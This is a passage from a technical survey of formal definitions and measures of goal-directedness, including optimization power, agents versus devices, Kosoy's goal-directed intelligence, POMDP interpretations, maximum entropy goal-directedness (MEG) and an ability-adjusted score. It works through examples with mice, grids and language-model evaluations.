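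Yudkowsky stressed that this condition concerns what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict human brains as we predict the moving parts of a machine, and would then not need to take the intentional stance towards people.

When the goal is unknown, an observer must use some of the evidence to support the hypothesis that an optimizer exists, some to infer its goal, and some to infer its power. Yudkowsky called any successful prediction left over an "epistemic profit". The 30 coin flips leave none, because naming the string as a goal takes 30 bits and saves only 30. Supposing that a mind exists then adds bits without improving prediction.

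### Evidence about an optimizer of unknown power

The penalty for specifying the power also partly addresses the objection that optimization power is a tail probability rather than a likelihood ratio. The reader who raised this objection granted that the score might work as evidence if an optimizer were equally likely to reach any number of bits.

We can calculate what happens in that case. Suppose outcomes vary continuously, and an optimizer, if there is one, is equally likely to reach any score from 0 to 1,000 bits. Its probability density is then 1/1,000 at every score s in that range. Without an optimizer, the density is 2^(−s)·ln 2, so

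log₂(likelihood ratio) = s − log₂(1,000 · ln 2) ≈ s − 9.4

A 5-bit result is evidence against an optimizer by a factor of about 22. A 10-bit result favours one by a factor of only 1.5, and a 20-bit result by about 1,500. Each extra bit doubles the ratio in favour of an optimizer, as Yudkowsky's interpretation of the score requires, but the first 9.4 bits only offset the penalty for not knowing the optimizer's power in advance.

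This depends on the flat distribution. In the reader's example, every optimizer reaches at least 100 bits, so a 10-bit result has zero probability if an optimizer is present, and observing one rules out an optimizer. The observer can't determine which distribution to use from the score alone.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues built both stances into a single calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* is described by a utility function, and its outputs are the actions it chooses to serve that function in some environment. The same system can have both kinds of description, so they ask which predicts its behaviour better.

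Let y be the outputs and x the inputs. Each class of hypotheses assigns the observed outputs an average probability:

M_device = Σ w_d · d(y|x), over all devices d

M_agent = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x), over all utility functions u

where the weights w are prior probabilities and π_u is the policy of an agent with utility function u. Orseau and colleagues give the two classes equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule gives

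P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

A class does well if one of its hypotheses predicts the behaviour and has a large enough weight. The weights therefore serve the same purpose as the message lengths in Yudkowsky's criterion.

For a general theory, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each device a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program, as in a Solomonoff prior. But a program that works out the best actions for any given goal is itself a device. Adding this program to the description of any agent turns it into the description of a device and lengthens it by a fixed number of bits, c. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed about 2^c to 1, however long one watches the system.

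Orseau and colleagues propose replacing this prior with the speed prior, which also penalizes computing time, including the time a device spends planning. This creates the opposite problem. Agent hypotheses are not penalized for planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's length, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). The doubling is only an example, and a different penalty would move the border between agents and devices.

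Real agents also make mistakes. The paper's agents choose one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are four possible actions and exactly one is best at each step, the probability of a sequence of T actions, of which B are best, is

(1/3)^(T−B) · 1 / [(T + 1) · (number of ways to choose B steps out of T)]

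For an agent with this goal, the probability of the sequence of actions is 1/11 if all ten are best and 1/4,455 if eight are. Choosing each action at random would give any particular sequence a probability of 1/1,048,576, so an agent with this goal remains a good explanation despite the two mistakes.

### The experiments with balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation in a small simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They steered a triangle along various paths and calculated how well each class of hypotheses predicted its moves.

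The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices could respond only to the last move and to what was in the cell ahead, which was empty or held a wall or one of the balloons. This gives 24 contexts and about 10^14 deterministic devices. In each context, the four moves start with probability 1/4 each, and these probabilities are updated after each move the triangle makes in that context. If the triangle makes the same move ten times in one context, the ten moves together have probability 1/286.

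The table gives the surprise of each path in nats, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
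| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because simple reactions are a poor explanation for a longer path to a balloon that is hard to reach. The paper's posterior for the wall-following path doesn't match its likelihoods, but a device is overwhelmingly more likely than an agent whether we use that posterior or recalculate it from the likelihoods.

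For the path on which the triangle changed target, the agent model allows the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. With a fixed goal, the model's surprise is 92.14 nats, and the triangle would have been classified as a device. The model with a changeable goal identified the green balloon as the new target only after the triangle had entered a corridor leading towards it.

These results match ordinary judgement, but they depend heavily on the short list of goals. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that a simple reactive rule makes this description unnecessary. The four goals didn't include running in circles. They didn't include avoiding walls either, so the experiment never compared the two descriptions of the wall-following triangle.

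The calculation can also favor a class that predicts poorly. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, because devices predicted the path slightly better than agents did. Treating every move as an even choice among four would have predicted it better than either class, with a surprise of only 138.6 nats. The 92% therefore doesn't mean that the triangle was reacting to its surroundings.

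### Small choices and lucky rocks

One of two criticisms that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made of this approach in *Discovering Agents* is that compression reveals little when a system has few possible behaviours. For example, a single choice between two options takes only one bit to describe, so attributing a goal to the agent cannot shorten the description.

The formulas in *Agents and Devices* confirm this and show that repetition doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses left or right in the same context, and an agent might prefer either. If the system chooses left T times in a row, the agent class and the device class both assign the sequence a probability of 1/(T + 1). The two probabilities also agree for every mixture of lefts and rights, because an agent with an unknown error rate fits the choices exactly as well as a device with an unknown habit. The probability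 that the system is an agent therefore stays at 50% however many choices are observed.

The other criticism is that the calculation uses only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit, however, would change the price if it learned that its customers had changed. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

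A large table that happens to list the best move in thousands of situations is a harder case for Orseau and colleagues than the rock, which can be described very briefly as a device that "stays where it is". No short mechanical rule reproduces the table, so their method favors the agent description even if nobody chose the entries for their effects. This isn't an error if prediction is the only standard, since the goal does predict the table's output. *Discovering Agents* instead looks at what the system would do under changed conditions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* keeps to prediction, but its score, MEG, measures how goal-directed a system is rather than giving a yes-or-no answer.

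### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's definition combines the cost of a goal with something very close to optimization power. Take a utility function U and some beliefs about the environment, and rank all policies by the expected utility they would obtain. Then draw a policy from a simplicity prior, which gives a policy whose shortest program has K bits a probability of about 2^(−K). If K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the utility function, the score of a policy π is roughly

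g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π) − K(U)

Kosoy's original statement is a condition on programs. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function and beliefs for which every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here ζ stands for the beliefs and ζ₀ for a simplicity prior over environments. The divergence penalizes contrived beliefs, such as expecting disaster after any departure from π. The two forms are close because a simplicity prior puts much of its probability on the shortest programs.

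Kosoy noted that once U and ζ are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and the simplicity prior as the baseline. Subtracting the goal's complexity then makes it possible to search for the goal. A utility function that rewards exactly one policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so g is close to zero. The coin that always lands heads also scores about zero, because a very short program can produce its behaviour. A policy scores highly only if it takes many more bits to describe than the goal it achieves.

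Suppose that stating the rules of Go and who wins takes 2,000 bits, and that the shortest program that plays as well as some strong player takes 50,000 bits. Ignoring the bits needed to specify beliefs, the player scores 48,000 bits. The 50,000-bit minimum holds only if running time matters, because a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, although it would never finish in practice. If that program took 3,000 bits, the strong player would score at most 1,000.

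A commenter on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* made the general version of this argument against a later form of the definition. A program that approximates perfect optimization needs only the goal, a fixed search method and a number that sets how thoroughly to search. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so extremely strong optimizers may have low scores. Kosoy agreed that the version of the definition without limits on computing is only a toy model.

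Kosoy's more realistic measure of complexity also counts the time and memory needed to prepare a policy and to run it. It uses the logarithm of time, so trying every string of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing n bits into the program. A short program that searches exhaustively then no longer counts as simple, and the strong Go player can score highly again. However, someone has to choose the relative weights of program length, time and memory, much as Orseau and colleagues had to choose how much to penalize a goal.

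The choice of programming language matters less, because changing it alters g by at most a fixed number of bits, as with other measures based on program length. Kosoy contrasts this with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Under some reference machines, the agent that scores highest on their measure repeats one action forever, because any other action carries too high a risk of trapping it in a state with no reward.

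Even a high score doesn't determine the goal completely. Kosoy had conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has an essentially unique utility function. A reader asked what happens if the utility of a Go position far from any that good play would reach changes from −1 to −1.01. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was false, because one can set utility to zero after any action that the best policy never takes, and the policy remains the best.

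The definition also requires someone to identify the policy before scoring it. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel score a program's source code instead, relative to a baseline mixture of policies, a prior and a loss function. They suggest simplicity priors for both the baseline and the beliefs. Because the source code determines the policy, this version can apply to a program that is part of the physical world it acts on.

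Ranking goals by g treats 2 to the power of the score as if it were a likelihood, so the likelihood-ratio objection applies here too. If we know that people are imperfect optimizers, a goal that makes someone's behaviour look nearly perfect may be less plausible than an equally simple goal that makes it look ordinarily competent.

### Beliefs that update consistently

An observer who can look inside a system may be able to ask more than whether a goal predicts its behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether the system's internal states can represent beliefs that change as a rational agent's would. They assume that the observer already knows exactly how the system works, so the interpretation is not meant to improve predictions.

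A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world and has to infer it from sensor readings. Its actions affect both the hidden state and the rewards it receives. To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, one assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. Two conditions must then hold:

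1. After every input, the machine's new internal state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old one.
2. The machine's output must be the best action for its current belief.

Biehl and Virgo's example has two hidden states and a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. They interpret m as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

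Suppose m is 0, so the machine is certain that the hidden state is 2. It takes action 1, after which both hidden states are equally likely under the assumed model. The model gives a sensor reading of 1 with probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. After that reading, Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine's own update rule moves m from 0 to exactly 0.25. If the reading is 2 instead, both calculations give 2/3. In either case m is above the threshold, so the machine takes action 2 next.

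The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so a machine with a badly mistaken model of its surroundings can still qualify. But the updating must follow Bayes' rule exactly, which excludes systems that only approximate it. The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically, and the machine never observes the rewards. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) also treats consistency over time as important, but uses a simpler kind of goal, an event whose probability the agent acts to maximize.

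Consistency limits which beliefs an observer can attribute to a machine, but it still allows trivial goals. For any deterministic machine, an observer can define the hidden state as a copy of the machine's internal state that changes with each input in the same way. The observer can then interpret the machine as certain of this hidden state and assign it a reward of 1 whenever it produces the output it actually produces. Under this interpretation, the machine's beliefs follow Bayes' rule and every output is optimal. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so a thermostat can count as an agent, as can a rock if it is treated as a machine with only one output.

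## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's choices than uniform random guessing does. It therefore gives a degree of goal-directedness, whereas Biehl and Virgo's conditions give only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines MEG, building on Dennett's intentional stance.

The paper's main example is a mouse at the centre of a small grid. Someone puts cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

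### From a causal model to a score

The calculation takes five steps.

1. *Model the system causally.* The observer draws a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The variables here are the cheese's location S, the mouse's move D, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. S influences D, and both influence T.
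2. *Choose the decisions and the targets.* The observer treats D as a decision and supposes that the mouse cares about T, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. *Build the most random policy for each attainable expected utility.* The mouse can attain any average from −1 to 1. For an average of 0.6, the most random policy goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on.
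4. *Find the one that best predicts the observed policy.* Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the mouse's actual moves.
5. *Subtract the accuracy of uniform guessing.*

If π is the observed policy, π′ ranges over the policies from step 3, and n is the number of options at a decision, then

MEG = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(D | observations) − ln(1/n) ) ]

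where the sum covers all the decisions.

Step 3 uses the most random policies so that the only assumptions about the mouse are its goal and how well it achieves it. The step includes every level of expected utility, so a mouse that is bad at getting cheese can still count as pursuing it.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor also goes there 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 nats, and the accuracy of uniform guessing is ln(1/2) = −0.69 nats. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

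We can interpret these numbers as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse goes to the cheese in eight of ten trials, the best predictor gives that sequence of moves 6.9 times the probability that random guessing does. This ratio amounts to 2.8 bits of evidence, or 0.28 bits per trial.

An observer with only recorded trials can replace the expected value with an average over them. This estimate tends to be too high because the observer picks the best predictor using the same trials. The paper incorrectly describes it as unbiased. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but in ten trials it goes to the cheese exactly five times only about a quarter of the time, and any other split counts as evidence of a goal. Its estimated score averages 0.08 bits per trial. More trials reduce the bias.

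### What changes the score and what doesn't

Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change MEG. If we triple the utilities and add 5, the policies that attained an average of 0.6 are the same ones that now attain 3 × 0.6 + 5 = 6.8. The set of predictors therefore stays the same, and so does the best predictor.

MEG adapts Brian Ziebart's method for inferring a utility function from behaviour as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. For a single decision, Ziebart's model gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility. Other researchers often put a known utility function directly into this formula. Unlike MEG, this older approach gives results that depend on the scale of the utilities. For the perfect mouse, the accuracy is −0.13 nats with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones,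 so the mouse seems more goal-directed even though its behaviour is the same. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

MEG avoids this by including a parameter, β, that adapts to the scale:

π′(d | s) = e^(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ e^(β·E[U | d′, s])

At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches the best possible policy. The 80% mouse has β = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the utilities double, β halves and the predictions don't change.

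The score can't be negative, because uniform guessing is always one of the predictors. It can't exceed the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, because no predictor can do better than give probability 1 to everything the system does. A system reaches this maximum if there is only one optimal policy and the system follows it. Two decisions with two options each allow at most 2 bits, and a hundred such decisions allow 100, so a system can score higher on a longer task.

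A system scores lower for following one of several equally good policies, because the predictor spreads its probability evenly over the best actions. Success is also more likely to be an accident in that case. If the system can't influence its utility at all, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these is the uniform policy, so the score is 0.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always finds it, because β can be negative and the predictors therefore include policies that do worse than chance. Getting the cheese in none of a hundred trials is as unlikely by chance as getting it in all of them. Making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random action would distinguish the two. The researchers mention this option but don't adopt it.

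### Unknown goals and later goals

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score over a class of utility functions, which might include every one on the target variables. With only "cheese" and "no cheese" as outcomes, there are three to try (preferring cheese, preferring its absence, and indifference), because all others are rescaled versions of these.

Orseau et al. and Kosoy both penalize complicated goals. MEG has no such penalty, but it excludes trivial goals by leaving the system's own actions out of the targets. A mouse that always moves left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for cheese because it gets the cheese only half the time. If the observer makes the move itself a target, the same mouse scores 1 bit for a utility function that rewards moving left.

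The choice of targets also affects how far ahead an observer has to look. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows in its theorem on pseudo-terminal goals that if every connection between the decisions and some later outcome runs through a set of earlier variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome.

Suppose a machine has eight buttons, one for each position of the dial, and a lamp that lights at X4 and above. If the machine always chooses X7, its goal-directedness with respect to the lamp is 1 bit, because the best predictor based on the lamp spreads its probability over four positions instead of eight. With respect to the dial's position it is 3 bits, because a utility function that favours X7 predicts the button exactly.

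The proof turns any utility function for the later outcome into one for the earlier variables by giving each dial position the average utility of the lamp states that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so any predictor derived from a goal about the lamp can also be derived from a goal about the dial. Other goals about the dial can only add predictors.

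An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's events must also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's, provided tomorrow is described fully enough. The mouse's final position is not a full enough description, because the cheese's location influences both where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. The perfect mouse finishes on the left in half of cases and on the right in the other half. A utility function on position alone predicts the same mixture wherever the cheese is, so the mouse scores 0 for position. If the targets also include the cheese's location, the score is 1 bit. For the same reason, the targets for a system that follows instructions should include the instructions.

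### Calculating the score over many steps

For longer tasks, the researchers give algorithms that apply to Markov decision processes, problems in which the agent observes the full state and the next state depends only on the current one and the action. When the utility function is known, the calculation needs to find only β:

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to give each action a soft value, Q. This is the utility of the current step plus the expected value of (1/β)·ln Σ e^(βQ) over the actions at the next step. For large positive β, this last quantity is close to the value of the best action.
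3. Give each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ).
4. Compare expected utilities. If the observed policy does better than the predictor, raise β; if it does worse, lower β. Return to step 2 until the two agree.

The last step works because the slope of the accuracy with respect to β equals the difference between the two expected utilities. The accuracy has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the highest. For the 80% mouse, starting from β = 0 and changing β by the full difference each time gives β = 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. If the observed policy is optimal, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

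When the utility function is unknown, a neural network assigns a utility to each state, and the second algorithm adjusts the network along with β. It raises the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than the predictor does, and lowers the utility of states it visits less often. This search may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

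### The CliffWorld experiments

The researchers tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For unknown goals, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and averaged several runs.

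In the first experiment, the agent acted at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise took the optimal action. Scores are in nats.

| ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the agent becomes more random, but with a known goal the score is low from the start. In the second experiment, an optimal agent with one goal square scored 37.8, so making a tenth of its actions random seems to remove most of the score. This is likely because random moves beside a cliff reduce the agent's expected utility so much that a far more random policy could match it by making its mistakes where they do little harm. When the goal is unknown, the network can learn a different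 utility function that fits the agent's actual mistakes better.

The second experiment kept the agent optimal and made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares along the top row and the last column.

| Goal squares | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the known goal falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four. The score for an unknown goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the one the agent was optimal for. The best-scoring goal can therefore be narrower than the goal that produced the behaviour.

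The first row also shows that the search fell short of the maximum. The highest score over all utility functions on states should be at least as high as the known utility function's score of 37.8, but the network reached only 34.3 on average.

### Random action as the baseline

The table shows, in bits, the optimization power of different mice, which measures outcomes, and their MEG, which measures choices. Optimization power is calculated relative to a mouse that moves at random, so getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0.

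| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average optimization power | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Never | 0 | 1 |

MEG gives no credit for luck, so the random mouse scores 0 instead of half a bit.

MEG is closely related to Garrabrant's measure, which is the least disturbance that would have achieved an equally good result. The best predictor always has the same expected utility as the observed policy, and the MEG score is that predictor's KL divergence from random action. MEG is therefore the smallest such divergence at which any policy could have attained that expected utility. For the machine with eight buttons, if utility equals the dial's index, the two measures agree on every result at least as good as the baseline but not on worse ones. Always choosing X0 scores 3 bits under MEG but nothing under Garrabrant's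 measure, where it counts as a loss.

Because the baseline is random action, the score depends on how the observer lists the actions. If the perfect mouse gains a third option, sitting still, its score rises from ln 2 nats (1 bit) to ln 3 nats (1.58 bits). Adding a hundred useless options to the original two raises it to 6.67 bits. Splitting the good action lowers the score. If the observer lists setting off towards the cheese with the left paw and with the right paw as separate actions, but moving away as one, the perfect mouse scores only 0.58 bits.

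Optimization power has the same weakness when its baseline is random action. The machine can either set the dial to X7 or spin it, and always setting it scores 1 bit under MEG. Listing eight strengths of spin as separate actions raises the score to 3.17 bits.

One can defend the higher scores as evidence of a goal, because a mouse with more ways to fail is less likely to succeed by accident. This defense is reasonable if a mouse without a goal would choose evenly among the listed options. But if the extra options exist only in the description, nothing about the mouse supports the higher score.

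### The choice and grain of variables

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that the score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. If the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when measured on its own actions, so the researchers advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. The variables may also leave out what a system is pursuing, because nobody thought to measure it.

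In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to reach a goal square in mazes drawn as text. In mazes with two equally short paths, one of which contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. In other mazes with a useless key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

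If reaching the goal square is the only target, the two short paths are equally good, so MEG can't measure the attraction to the key. If the observer adds the key as a target and treats the 67.3% as a single choice between two paths, a liking for keys has an MEG of about 0.09 bits.

The score also depends on how finely the target variable divides the outcomes. The machine that always chooses X7 scores 3 bits if the target distinguishes all eight positions, but 1 bit if it distinguishes only the upper half from the lower half. The researchers therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness. A low score may mean only that the wrong variables were chosen.

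### New situations, access and cost

MEG measures prediction only in the situations that a system actually meets, so a small difference in behaviour can greatly change the score by changing which situations those are. Suppose two robots follow the same rules except at the entrance to a building. One enters a corridor with 100 junctions, where its rules always lead it through the better of two doors. The other enters a corridor where the same rules make it choose at random. If the first corridor is also the better one to enter, the first robot scores 101 bits. The second scores at most 1 bit, even though each robot would behave exactly like the other if placed in the other's corridor.

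A goal can also predict a system's behaviour well in one setting and fail in another. The researchers suggest calculating MEG after deliberately changing the environment, which might separate the system's real goal from one that happens to coincide with it. They leave this for later work. Arghal and colleagues explain that Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that any inference about a system's goals from its behaviour becomes less reliable when its internal model of the world differs from its real environment, or when conditions shift.

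To calculate MEG, the observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment and measure the utility they attain, so a record of what the system did is not enough. Running other policies is easy in a simulated grid but rarely possible for a company or an animal in the wild. The researchers ran their experiments on a laptop, and they warn that the calculation may be impractical in environments with many variables.

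### Separating goals from ability

A system can do badly because it doesn't care about a goal or because it isn't able to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticized earlier measures, including MEG, for ignoring this difference. Tom Everitt had also helped develop MEG. The new measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

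where R is the system's average reward, R₀ is the average reward of random action, and R_c is the most that a system with the same abilities could obtain. A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. Adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. Another always knows where the cheese is but goes there only 80% of the time. If reaching the cheese earns +1 and missing it earns −1, each mouse averages 0.6. The first could not do better, so its GD is 1. The second could average 1, so its GD is 0.6.

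MEG gives both mice 0.28 bits if the causal model records only where the cheese is. But if the model includes the smell as the first mouse's observation, following the smell is that mouse's only optimal policy, and it scores the full bit. The criticism is therefore weaker when an agent is limited by its senses and the model includes those limits, but it still applies when the agent can't work out what to do with the information it has.

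To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues divided tasks into parts. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error averaging about a tenth of a block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate a block's height. The researchers used its errors on that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the full task.

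Tests in the spring of 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each number of blocks from three to five. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements to identify the tallest blocks. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks.

GD also depends on the list of actions, but less than MEG does. For the mouse that knows where the cheese is and goes there 80% of the time, adding a useless third action lowers the average reward of acting at random from 0 to −1/3 and raises GD from 0.6 to 0.7. GD stays below 0.8 however many useless actions the observer adds, while the perfect mouse's MEG has no upper limit.

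### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue against treating goal-directedness as an objective property. As part of that argument, they challenge MEG by changing the mouse example. They first remove the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining it, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

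MEG gives the opposite result. In the empty grid, no policy changes the mouse's chance of getting cheese, so every mouse scores 0 for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available there, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. A mouse that ignores available cheese and moves at random gets the same score.

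The measure cannot distinguish a hungry mouse from an indifferent one in the empty grid. Both score 0, although the hungry mouse would run to any cheese that appeared. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the general caveat that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not prove its absence.

Next they replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move. They accept that the result about causal influence may already cover this case. It does, because a stone has only one available action and ln 1 = 0, so its score is 0 for every goal.

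Their third variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They argue that the result may or may not apply, depending on how one formalizes influence. The theorem as stated requires that the decision have no causal path to the utility, and one could draw a causal arrow from the mouse's move to its fate. The score is still 0, because all policies have the same expected utility, which is all the proof needs. An observer who also counts the route as a target can get a higher score, so the description does matter, but only in the way the researchers had already acknowledged.

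As defined, the measure by Everitt and colleagues can't handle such cases, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it could in theory by taking ability into account. The stone and the mouse near the black hole do exactly as well as random action, as would any system with the same abilities, so GD is zero divided by zero.

### Two mice and two kinds of cheese

In a harder example, two mice share the grid. Each smells the cheese, observes the other's decision and chooses where to go. If each decision causes the other, the diagram contains a loop, which a causal Bayesian network doesn't allow. When the mice compete, each mouse's best move also depends on how the other decides. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that game-theoretic methods can handle such situations, but that the computation required grows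 exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The result about causal influence doesn't help here, because both mice can affect who gets the cheese. But part of the difficulty comes from the set-up. Two mice that move at the same moment can't respond to each other's moves, and if each responds to the other's previous move, the diagram has no loop. MEG also takes the policies as given, so calculating it doesn't require working out how rational mice would play. An observer can treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first one's environment and score the first mouse as usual.

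This requires knowing how the second mouse would respond to moves that the first has never made. It also fails if the second mouse learns during the experiment and changes its policy. The objection therefore adds to the problems of access and cost that the researchers list, and it matters most for people and companies, which constantly adapt to each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to stop its hunger, or cheese it can eat now. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

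If the grid contains only one piece of cheese, many of these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Offering the mouse a choice can distinguish them. Suppose it can go to cheddar, to mozzarella or to an empty corner. The table gives the score in bits for two possible goals, each with a utility of 1 for outcomes that satisfy it and 0 for all others.

| What the mouse does | Goal: any cheese | Goal: cheddar |
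|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Takes either cheese equally often | 0.58 | 0.08 |

MEG favours the right goal in both rows, as long as the observer has thought of that goal and can supply the cheese. But each test settles only one distinction. The mouse that always takes the cheddar might be choosing it for its colour, and testing this would require cheddar of another colour.

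## Tests that intervene on a system or examine its internals

A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the highest possible MEG score, whether it chooses its moves because they lead to cheese or has a fixed reflex that turns it towards the smell. We can't tell which from its behaviour under the original conditions, however long we watch. To find out, we have to change what its moves do or look inside the mouse. Suppose the floor starts to carry the mouse left whenever it steps right, and right whenever it steps left. A mouse that wants cheese can learn to step the other way, while a mouse with a fixed reflex keeps missing the cheese.

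### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues turned their definition of agents, which requires this kind of adaptation, into a formal test. An experimenter chooses a set of variables, runs experiments on them, and gets a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities. The experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand what the system optimizes for or which part makes the decisions.

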